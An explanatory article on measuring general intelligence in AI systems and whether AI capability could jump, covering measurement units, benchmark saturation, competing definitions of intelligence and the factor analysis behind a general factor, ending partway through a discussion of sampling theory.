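# Measuring general intelligence in AI systems, and whether AI capability can jump

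## The two questions and the basic terms

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often want to say how capable a system is overall, not only how well it plays chess or translates French. That raises two questions. The first is whether a single number can describe a system's general capability, roughly as psychologists use an IQ score for a person, and where current systems would fall on that scale. The second is whether capability could rise very suddenly, especially if AI systems start designing their own successors.

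Both questions are older than today's AI systems. The idea of measuring general intelligence with a single number comes from psychology. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and even in telling musical tones apart, which he attributed to a common "General Intelligence". The idea of a sudden rise in capability goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

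The two questions belong together because nobody observes capability directly. We only see test scores rise or jump, so we can't say whether capability jumped without specifying which tasks a score covers and what units it uses.

The choice of units alone can change the answer. The philosopher Toby Ord uses chess as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess players have Elo ratings, which depend on their results against one another. If draws are ignored, a player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps multiply the odds by the same factor. Suppose a chess program gains 400 points every year.

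| Year | Elo rating | Odds against a player rated 1,000 | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1,400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 1,800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 4 | 2,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The columns all describe the same program, whose progress is steady in Elo, exponential in odds, and almost stops after the second year when measured by share of games won. Ord objects to papers that contrast linear progress in computer chess with progress in other fields, because the same chess record is exponential on an equally natural scale. The four years are in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them differ in relative size, and a claim that capability jumped is a claim about the size of those gaps.

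One measure can even go to infinity while another changes only slightly. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9% it fails about once in 1,000. If it reached 100%, the average run between failures would be infinite. Ord points out that an engineer plotting the time between failures would see the curve rise without limit, while one plotting reliability would see it reach 100%.

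### Language models and how developers train them

Most of the recent evidence on both questions concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes some text and gives a probability for every fragment that could come next. After "the capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To write an answer, the software repeatedly picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

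A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. A training algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that the next output comes closer. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts of geography into the network. "Large" refers to the number of weights, which is in the billions.

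Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

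Growth like this is why so many AI charts use a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the final year of a series that grows fivefold a year takes up four-fifths of the height, whichever year that is, so the chart always seems to end with a sudden take-off. Dror Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots Epoch's data with a tenfold increase for each step up the axis. Growth by the same factor each year then appears as a straight line, and a change in that factor would appear as a bend.

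Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train their models. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains how Epoch estimates the missing figures from the hardware and training time, from the cost, or, in some cases, from the model's test scores. A study of how test scores depend on compute should exclude the estimates based on test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

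Training begins with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet, predicting each next fragment and being corrected against the one that actually follows. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. After pretraining, a model can plausibly continue almost any text, including text that is wrong.

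Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can reflect human preferences between replies. In mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. Training on automatic checks pushes the model towards correct results, however it reaches them, rather than towards what people have written, as pretraining does. This kind of training can't be used for the many worthwhile tasks that have no such check.

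A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before it answers. The text it writes while doing so is called its chain of thought. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares models with and without a chain of thought on a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without one answered "sugar cube" and then forced an interpretation of every line to fit. The reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean.

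Generating all this extra text takes compute at the time of use, on top of the compute for training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the accuracy of the full o1 model improved smoothly as either kind of compute grew, on charts with a logarithmic compute axis. A reasoning model therefore has no single level of performance, because how well it does depends partly on how long it runs.

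### Benchmarks, variance and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including chemistry and law.

The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of units. In OpenAI's tests, going from GPT-4o to the later model o1 raised the score from 12% to 74% on AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States, but only from 88% to a little over 90% on MMLU. The AIME score also depends on the procedure. It was 74% when o1 answered each problem once, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers per problem, and 93% when a separate scoring function chose among 1,000 answers.

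MMLU had little room left to show a difference, and variance can quantify this. Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is, by squaring each score's distance from the average and then averaging the squares. Five models that score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 have a variance of 200, while five that score 95, 96, 96, 96 and 97 have a variance of 0.4.

A benchmark saturates when the best models bunch together near the top of the scale and their scores no longer distinguish them. The highest achievable score may be below 100%, since some questions are ambiguous and some answer keys contain mistakes. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores on MMLU and got a ceiling of 94%, though the fit used only seven points.

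*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly, with two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant. For example, all the leading models might be stuck at 30% until a new training method separates their scores again.

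Akhtar and colleagues measure how far the process has gone by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference one would expect from chance in the choice of questions. If the result is R, their saturation index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when there is no gap and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, scores of 95% for the best model and 94% for the fifth-best give an index of 0.91, in the highest of their five bands. Scores of 70% and 55% give an index below 0.01, in the lowest band.

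Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 benchmarks and found 29 of them saturated. That count depends partly on how the index treats benchmark size. To keep the largest benchmarks from dominating, the calculation replaces the number of questions with its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. Without this adjustment, the index for scores of 95% and 94% on a benchmark of that size would drop from 0.91 to almost nothing. When they removed the adjustment, the benchmarks kept much the same order from most to least saturated, but only 18% stayed in the same band. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring band. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a high value can indicate either stagnation or saturation.

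Developers deal with saturation by moving to harder tests. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the best models did so well on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that neither could distinguish between them any longer. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that by August 2026 the developers of frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were not reporting scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a selection of problems from MATH. Saturation is the likely reason, although a company may also drop a benchmark to save money or to make its model look better.

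This turnover makes jumps harder to detect. Scores on a single benchmark flatten out near the maximum however fast the models are improving, and a chart that switches to a harder benchmark combines scores that are not comparable.

### Correlation

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. A correlation of +1 means that the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend. At one preparatory school, Spearman found a correlation of 0.83 between boys' standing in classics and in French, and 0.63 between their standing in classics and their musical talent.

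The square of the correlation between two sets of scores gives the share of the variance in one that a straight-line prediction from the other explains. That share is about 69% for classics and French and about 40% for classics and music, so there can be many exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from a top student.

A benchmark can correlate with others only if models' scores on it vary. If every model scores 96%, give or take a point, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and the benchmark will look unrelated to all the others even if it tests the same ability. Krakauer concludes that a saturated benchmark is useless for the kind of analysis that Spearman began. Psychologists can use a test for decades, but he notes that language model benchmarks saturate and are replaced within months, so the set of tests that can reveal a common factor keeps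 changing along with the models.

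## What general intelligence could mean for a machine

Measuring a machine's general intelligence requires defining it first. Researchers use at least four definitions, which call for different tests and can lead to very different ratings of the same machine.

Krakauer points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. To measure it in machines, researchers would give many AI systems the same varied tests and calculate how much of the variation in scores a single common factor explains.

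### Success across all possible environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence that would also cover dogs, flies and robots. They collected experts' definitions and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets $1 if it is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess, so it will earn more than an agent that can't learn.

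Legg and Hutter's formula for the universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total available reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

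Some weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests rely on it too. If a question asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but the expected answer is 10, only because its rule is simpler.

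*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Preferring simple explanations is also different from giving simple environments the most weight. The tasks we want machines to do, such as running a hospital, would take very long programs to describe, so they would barely affect the score.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To find the shortest program for something, you would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever and no general method can identify them all. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

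The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which is set by the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes each length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a fixed-length program can translate between them, but that can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose environment A takes 3 bits to describe and environment B takes 5 on one machine, while on another machine A takes 5 and B takes 3. An agent that succeeds only in A earns 1/8 on the first machine and 1/32 on the second, and an agent that succeeds only in B earns 1/32 on the first and 1/8 on the second. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant way to remove the problem.

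They don't know how well people would do, either. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, and they suggest our universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC puzzles

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) rejects a universal scale of intelligence. People can find a nearly optimal short route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when the goal is the longest route. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that we can compare intelligence only within a chosen range of tasks. For AI, Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to people.

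Chollet's main argument is that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer that about a machine.

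Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it wasn't prepared for. Roughly, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is an average over all the tasks in the chosen range, weighted by how much people value each task. To put the terms on a common scale, Chollet compares them with the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program still missing after combining the system's initial state with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If nothing is missing, the task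 adds nothing to the score.

For example, two systems might reach the same skill, set at 1, on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 0.8 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. On Chollet's definition, the first is twice as intelligent, even though both are equally skilled at the task. The formula relies on shortest programs, so, like Υ, it can only be approximated.

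*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Chollet presents the definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim that it covers everything we mean by intelligence.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is Chollet's attempt to turn the definition into a test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by completing a symmetrical pattern or picking out the shape that appears most often. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and has to work out the size of the second, up to 30 by 30 cells, and fill in every cell. The test-taker gets three tries, and only an exact match counts.

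This design makes it harder for developers to raise a system's score with more training data or built-in knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule and only a handful of examples, so a system has little to practise on. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. They assume only knowledge that some developmental psychologists think people are born with: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. Chollet also kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't work out the rules and program them in.

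An ARC score only roughly approximates the formula. It is the share of puzzles solved, not divided by prior knowledge or experience, and Chollet admits that ARC doesn't quantify how much generalisation each puzzle demands. He also warned that ARC might have shortcuts. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), developers beat the first version by scaling up compute, which the harder ARC-AGI-2 is meant to prevent. The paper also raises the worry that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

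*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. But it compares their cost, while Chollet's formula counts information. A system can be cheap to run because its developers trained it on a huge number of similar puzzles.

### Comparison with people

Another approach is to compare machines directly with people. It is common in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that is about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks.

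In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) rate performance and generality separately. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th, and a Virtuoso system (which they later renamed "Exceptional") the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. In 2023 they classed chatbots such as ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and placed no system at any higher general level.

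These levels are easy to understand but coarse. A system that already outperforms everyone can't move up a level, however much it improves. If most skilled people are about equally good at something, a small improvement could take a system from Competent to Expert. The scale for generality is coarser still, since it only classes systems as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

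Any such scheme needs a list of what to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already taken a similar approach and included scores. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of research into how people's test scores correlate. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

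*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how the list for machines was derived. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and rearranged the rest into ten, each worth 10% of the total score. They describe the tasks to test and give examples, rather than fixing a set of questions. To test long-term memory storage, you might ask the system to summarise the ending of a story you showed it the day before. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, which makes the score harder to game but means that two graders could disagree.

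They applied the method to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
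| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or sound. If we count only the other eight abilities, the scores are 34% and 59%. Adding new senses to a model raises its score on this scale, but whether it makes the model more intelligent is debatable.

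Equal weights are hard to justify. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to encourage breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage, and so a kind of amnesia, could still score 90% overall. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

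*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to an ordinary average because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and proposes a family of other averages. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A zero on any ability then makes the overall score zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%. This seems too harsh, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits a geometric mean better than a sum.

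The choice of average can also determine whether progress looks sudden. If OpenAI had raised GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage from 0 to 1 out of 10 and changed nothing else, the ordinary total would have risen from 57% to 58%, while the geometric mean would have jumped from 0% to 49%.

### Four hard cases

The definitions are easiest to compare on systems that are impressive in one way and limited in another. The table gives a rough rating for each. Some ratings come from the papers' own discussions of chess engines, amnesia and search tools, and the others follow from the definitions.

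| System | Common factor | Universal intelligence | Learning efficiency | Levels of AGI | Ten abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | Very low | Near zero | Up to Superhuman, but narrow | Near zero |
| Bundle of specialist programs | High if the tests match its specialities | Low | Near zero | Possibly general | Possibly very high |
| System that does every known task but can't learn | Very high | Depends on unfamiliar environments | Near zero | High, except on learning | About 89% |
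| Strong model given tools | Usually higher | Higher if the tools belong to the agent | Could rise or fall | Higher | Little change intended |

None of the definitions makes a chess engine generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. That program can exploit simple patterns in many environments, while Deep Blue can only play chess. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who built Deep Blue. Morris and colleagues give chess engines the most credit because their scale rates skill separately from breadth. They classify Deep Blue as Virtuoso Narrow AI and the modern engine Stockfish as Superhuman Narrow AI.

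**A bundle of specialist programs behind one interface** might look to the user like a single system that can translate, diagnose illnesses and play chess. Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a broad enough bundle could count as general. It could also do well on tests of the ten abilities, although many of those tests require several abilities at once, which would be difficult for programs that can't work together.

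The bundle of specialist systems would score badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. The measure doesn't depend on how a system works inside, but each specialist task takes a long program to describe and so has a tiny weight, and the bundle couldn't handle most of the simple environments that dominate the sum. Legg and Hutter similarly point out that a collection of algorithms for standard IQ test questions could get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else. Chollet would see a set of existing skills with no ability to acquire new ones.

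A common factor is a property of a population of systems, so testing one system can't reveal it. Suppose twenty companies each sell a bundle of separate programs for translation, diagnosis and chess, and the richer companies buy better programs of every kind. Scores on the three tasks would correlate across bundles, producing a strong common factor even though the programs have nothing in common. Krakauer distinguishes this kind of statistical regularity from a single underlying capacity that causes the correlations. A strong common factor is evidence of the regularity but doesn't establish that such a capacity exists.

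The definitions disagree most about **a system that does every known task but can't learn a new one**. It would get top marks on any set of familiar tests, so its score on the common factor would be as high as possible. In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose 10% for long-term memory storage and probably another 1% for a test of adapting to unstated rules, leaving 89%. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks that matter, so it would fall short there too, but it could still be at a high level on most tasks.

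Chollet would say that a system whose builders had prepared it for known tasks has almost no intelligence. He says a program that merely records an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Legg and Hutter disagree in principle. They don't care whether a system uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of ready-made answers, as long as it really succeeds in a huge range of environments. But known tasks are a tiny part of that range, and an agent often has to learn from its rewards to do well in an unfamiliar environment. The system would score highly on their measure only if its builders had somehow prepared it for the unfamiliar environments too.

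A company that wants software for a fixed list of jobs may not care that the software can't learn. But the ability to learn matters much more for predicting whether AI could keep improving itself, because research consists largely of tasks that nobody has done before.

Whether a strong model is more intelligent with tools than without them depends on whether the tools count as part of the agent. Adding a calculator to the agent raises its universal intelligence. If the calculator is part of the environment instead, the agent is exactly as intelligent as before and has moved to an easier environment. Legg and Hutter's formula works either way and doesn't settle which is right.

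On Chollet's definition, giving a model a tool could raise or lower its intelligence score, depending on the tool. A database that already contains the answers adds to prior knowledge as well as to skill, so it could lower the score. A general-purpose programming tool contains little information about any particular task, and if it helps the model learn from fewer examples, the score should rise. Morris and colleagues focus on capabilities, so they would have reason to credit the model with whatever it can do with its tools.

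Hendrycks and colleagues are much less willing to do so. They describe web search as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides a model's unreliable recall and its lack of a lasting memory for its own experiences. They say the same of giving a model huge amounts of text to read each session because it can't remember the last one. The workaround may be good enough for a user who just wants a correct answer, but when tracking progress, it is important to treat tools the same way every time. If last year's models were tested without tools and this year's are tested with them, the scores could jump even if the models had hardly changed.

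## The general factor in test scores and how it is calculated

Psychologists call a set of tests a positive manifold when every pair correlates positively. They use those correlations to calculate a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for as much of the variation in the scores as possible. By convention, this factor is called g for people and G for AI models. The calculation is the same for both, so "subject" below can mean a person or a model.

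### From a table of scores to a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has one row per subject and one column per test. Tests can use different scales, so the first step is to standardise each column. You subtract the column's average from every score and divide the result by the column's standard deviation, which is the square root of its variance. A score of 80 on a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 becomes 2, or two standard deviations above average. Every standardised column has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

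The second step is to work out the correlation between every pair of tests. With standardised scores, you multiply each subject's two scores together and average the products. The results go into a square table, the correlation matrix. For three tests whose correlations are all 0.8, it looks like this:

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Test B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
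| Test C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The third step is to find the weighted total of the tests that spreads the subjects out the most. Larger weights would always increase the spread, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best weights are the matrix's first eigenvector, and the variance of the total is the first eigenvalue, which is the largest. Multiplying the matrix by an eigenvector only scales the eigenvector, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each row of the matrix adds up to 2.6, so multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives (2.6, 2.6, 2.6). The first eigenvalue is 2.6, and each test gets a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58.

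This weighted total is the first principal component. The second is the most spread-out weighted total that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests. In the example, the second component could be the difference between tests A and B. Its eigenvalue is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the third eigenvalue is also 0.2.

The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, since each test has a variance of 1. The first component therefore accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance. If every pair of n tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Three uncorrelated tests would still give 33%, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

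A test's loading is its correlation with the component. It equals the test's weight multiplied by the square root of the component's eigenvalue. In the example, each test has a loading of 0.58 × 1.61 = 0.93. Krakauer calls the weight itself the loading, so loadings from different papers may not be comparable.

Finally, each subject gets a score on the component. Someone with standardised scores of 1, 1 and 0 has a weighted total of 1.15. Dividing this by the component's standard deviation, 1.61, puts them 0.72 standard deviations above average. The score is relative to the other subjects in the table, so adding stronger subjects would lower it even if this person's answers stayed the same.

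### Factor analysis and parallel analysis

Principal component analysis only re-expresses the scores as weighted sums, while factor analysis also makes an assumption about what produces them. The simplest version assumes that each standardised score is the test's loading times an unobserved factor, plus a part unique to that test, which includes measurement error. If that is right, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings.

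A single factor fits Spearman's school data well. With loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French and 0.65 for music, it predicts correlations of 0.84 between classics and French and 0.62 between classics and music, both within 0.01 of the observed values.

In the three-test example, each loading is √0.8, or 0.89, so the factor accounts for 80% of the variance, while the component accounts for 87%. The component's share is higher because it also includes some of the variance unique to each test. The gap can be large when there are few tests and they correlate weakly. If the three correlations were 0.3, the component would account for 53% of the variance and the factor only 30%. With 20 tests and the same correlations, the component's share would fall to 34%. Jensen (1984) writes in *General Intelligence Factor* that the two methods usually give only slightly different results for human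 tests.

Either method can produce several factors, and the analyst has to decide how many to keep. One old rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a component accounts for more variance than a single test. But even random data will give a first eigenvalue above 1, because the eigenvalues average exactly 1 and some tests will correlate by chance in a small sample.

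Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, measures how large the eigenvalues get by chance. One version shuffles each test's scores among the subjects, separately for each test, which destroys any real correlation between tests. The analyst recalculates the eigenvalues, repeats this thousands of times, and keeps a component only if its real eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled data. When Krakauer did this with nine language models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. The Kaiser criterion would have kept that component, but parallel analysis rejected it because the cut-off from 10,000 shuffles was 1.92.

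### The same figures without a shared ability

Parallel analysis can rule out chance as the reason tests correlate, but it can't show what the reason is. Suppose two generations of AI models contain the same number of models. Within each generation, scores on each of three tests have a standard deviation of 1, and the tests are uncorrelated. A model that beats its contemporaries at mathematics is no more likely than the others to beat them at translation. The newer generation averages 4 points higher on every test.

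When all the models are put in one table, the overall average on each test lies halfway between the two generations' averages, 2 points from each. The variance of each test is the variance within a generation plus the square of that distance, 1 + 2² = 5. For two different tests, the average product of the distances from the mean is 0 + 2 × 2 = 4, where the first term is 0 because the tests are uncorrelated within a generation. The correlation between the two tests is therefore 4/5 = 0.8.

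This is the same matrix as in the first example. The eigenvalues are again 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first component accounts for 87% of the variance, and with enough models it would easily pass parallel analysis. Yet it mostly reflects which generation a model belongs to. If you analysed either generation alone, every correlation would be 0 and the first component would account for only 33% of the variance.

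If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the pooled correlation is d²/(d² + 4), so a gap of two standard deviations is enough for a correlation of 0.5.

The pooled scores share a common cause, the date of release, which is not an ability. Developers might have improved three unrelated skills at once, or one underlying ability that all models of a generation share equally, and the table is consistent with either. Similarly, in a group of six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds, vocabulary correlates with shoe size because both increase with age. This is one reason IQ tests compare people with others of their own age. For AI models, the analyst can look within a generation or subtract the trend over time. In Krakauer's data on 19 language models, subtracting the trend reduced the first component's share from 90% to 77%.

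### What psychologists have found in people

In people, the positive manifold doesn't depend on mixing age groups. Hundreds of studies have found it, and *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) calls it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests. It adds that researchers have also found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

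By one estimate, the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human scores, while Krakauer gives 40 to 60% for the first principal component. We would expect about these figures from the average correlation between tests, because when many tests correlate roughly equally, the first component's share is only slightly higher than that correlation.

The choice of tests also makes little difference to the general factor, as long as the tests are varied. Krakauer cites Johnson and colleagues (2004), who found that general factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated at more than 0.95. Spearman had expected this and called it "the indifference of the indicator". This consistency makes the factor much more useful as a measure of something general.

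Still, g alone does not explain all the correlations between tests. Spearman's original theory had only g and a specific factor for each test, but vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mentally rotating shapes, even after allowing for g. In the 1930s Louis Thurstone instead proposed a set of separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal comprehension, number and spatial visualisation. His analysis found no g, but Jensen explains that this was because his method spread the general factor's variance across the primary abilities. Once Thurstone allowed those abilities to correlate, a factor analysis of their correlations produced g again.

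John Carroll reanalysed many earlier studies in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and found a three-level hierarchy that became part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The hierarchy has g at the top, eight broad abilities such as visual perception and processing speed in the middle, and narrow abilities at the bottom.

A hierarchy with g at the top describes the correlations between test scores well, but the correlations don't require a g. Kovacs and Conway point out that a model with correlated broad abilities and no g can usually describe the same data. That model doesn't explain why the broad abilities correlate, and the question is whether g does.

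### A summary or a cause

As a statistical summary, g is hardly controversial. If all the correlations in a matrix are positive (the positive manifold), you can always extract a general factor on which every test loads positively. Once you know the correlations are all positive, finding this factor adds only a measure of their strength. The controversial claim is that g is also something real, such as mental energy or the speed of the brain, that causes people to do well on all kinds of tests. Kovacs and Conway (2019) warn that without independent evidence of such a cause, g offers only an "illusion of explanation".

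The general factor, g, describes differences between people rather than what goes on inside one person. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would have no g, because nobody would be left to differ from. Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, agreed that it is not a mental process.

Some evidence counts against the idea that people use a single ability for every test. Damage to one part of the brain can impair verbal skills and leave spatial skills intact, and damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Average scores on some reasoning tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, but scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic have risen by only 2 or 3 in half a century. Kovacs and Conway concede that defenders of g can attribute such changes to the specific abilities below it. Three theories explain the positive manifold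 without a general cause.

**Sampling theory** is the oldest. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that tests will correlate if each draws on many small, independent mental elements and the selections overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally important elements and each test uses a random 80. Two tests then share 64 elements on average, so their correlation is 64/80 = 0.8. Three such tests produce the same matrix as before, although no single element matters much. Tests that use more elements have higher loadings, which fits the finding that complex tests load more strongly on g. Bartholomew and colleagues later proved that statistics alone can't distinguish Thomson's model from one with a real g.

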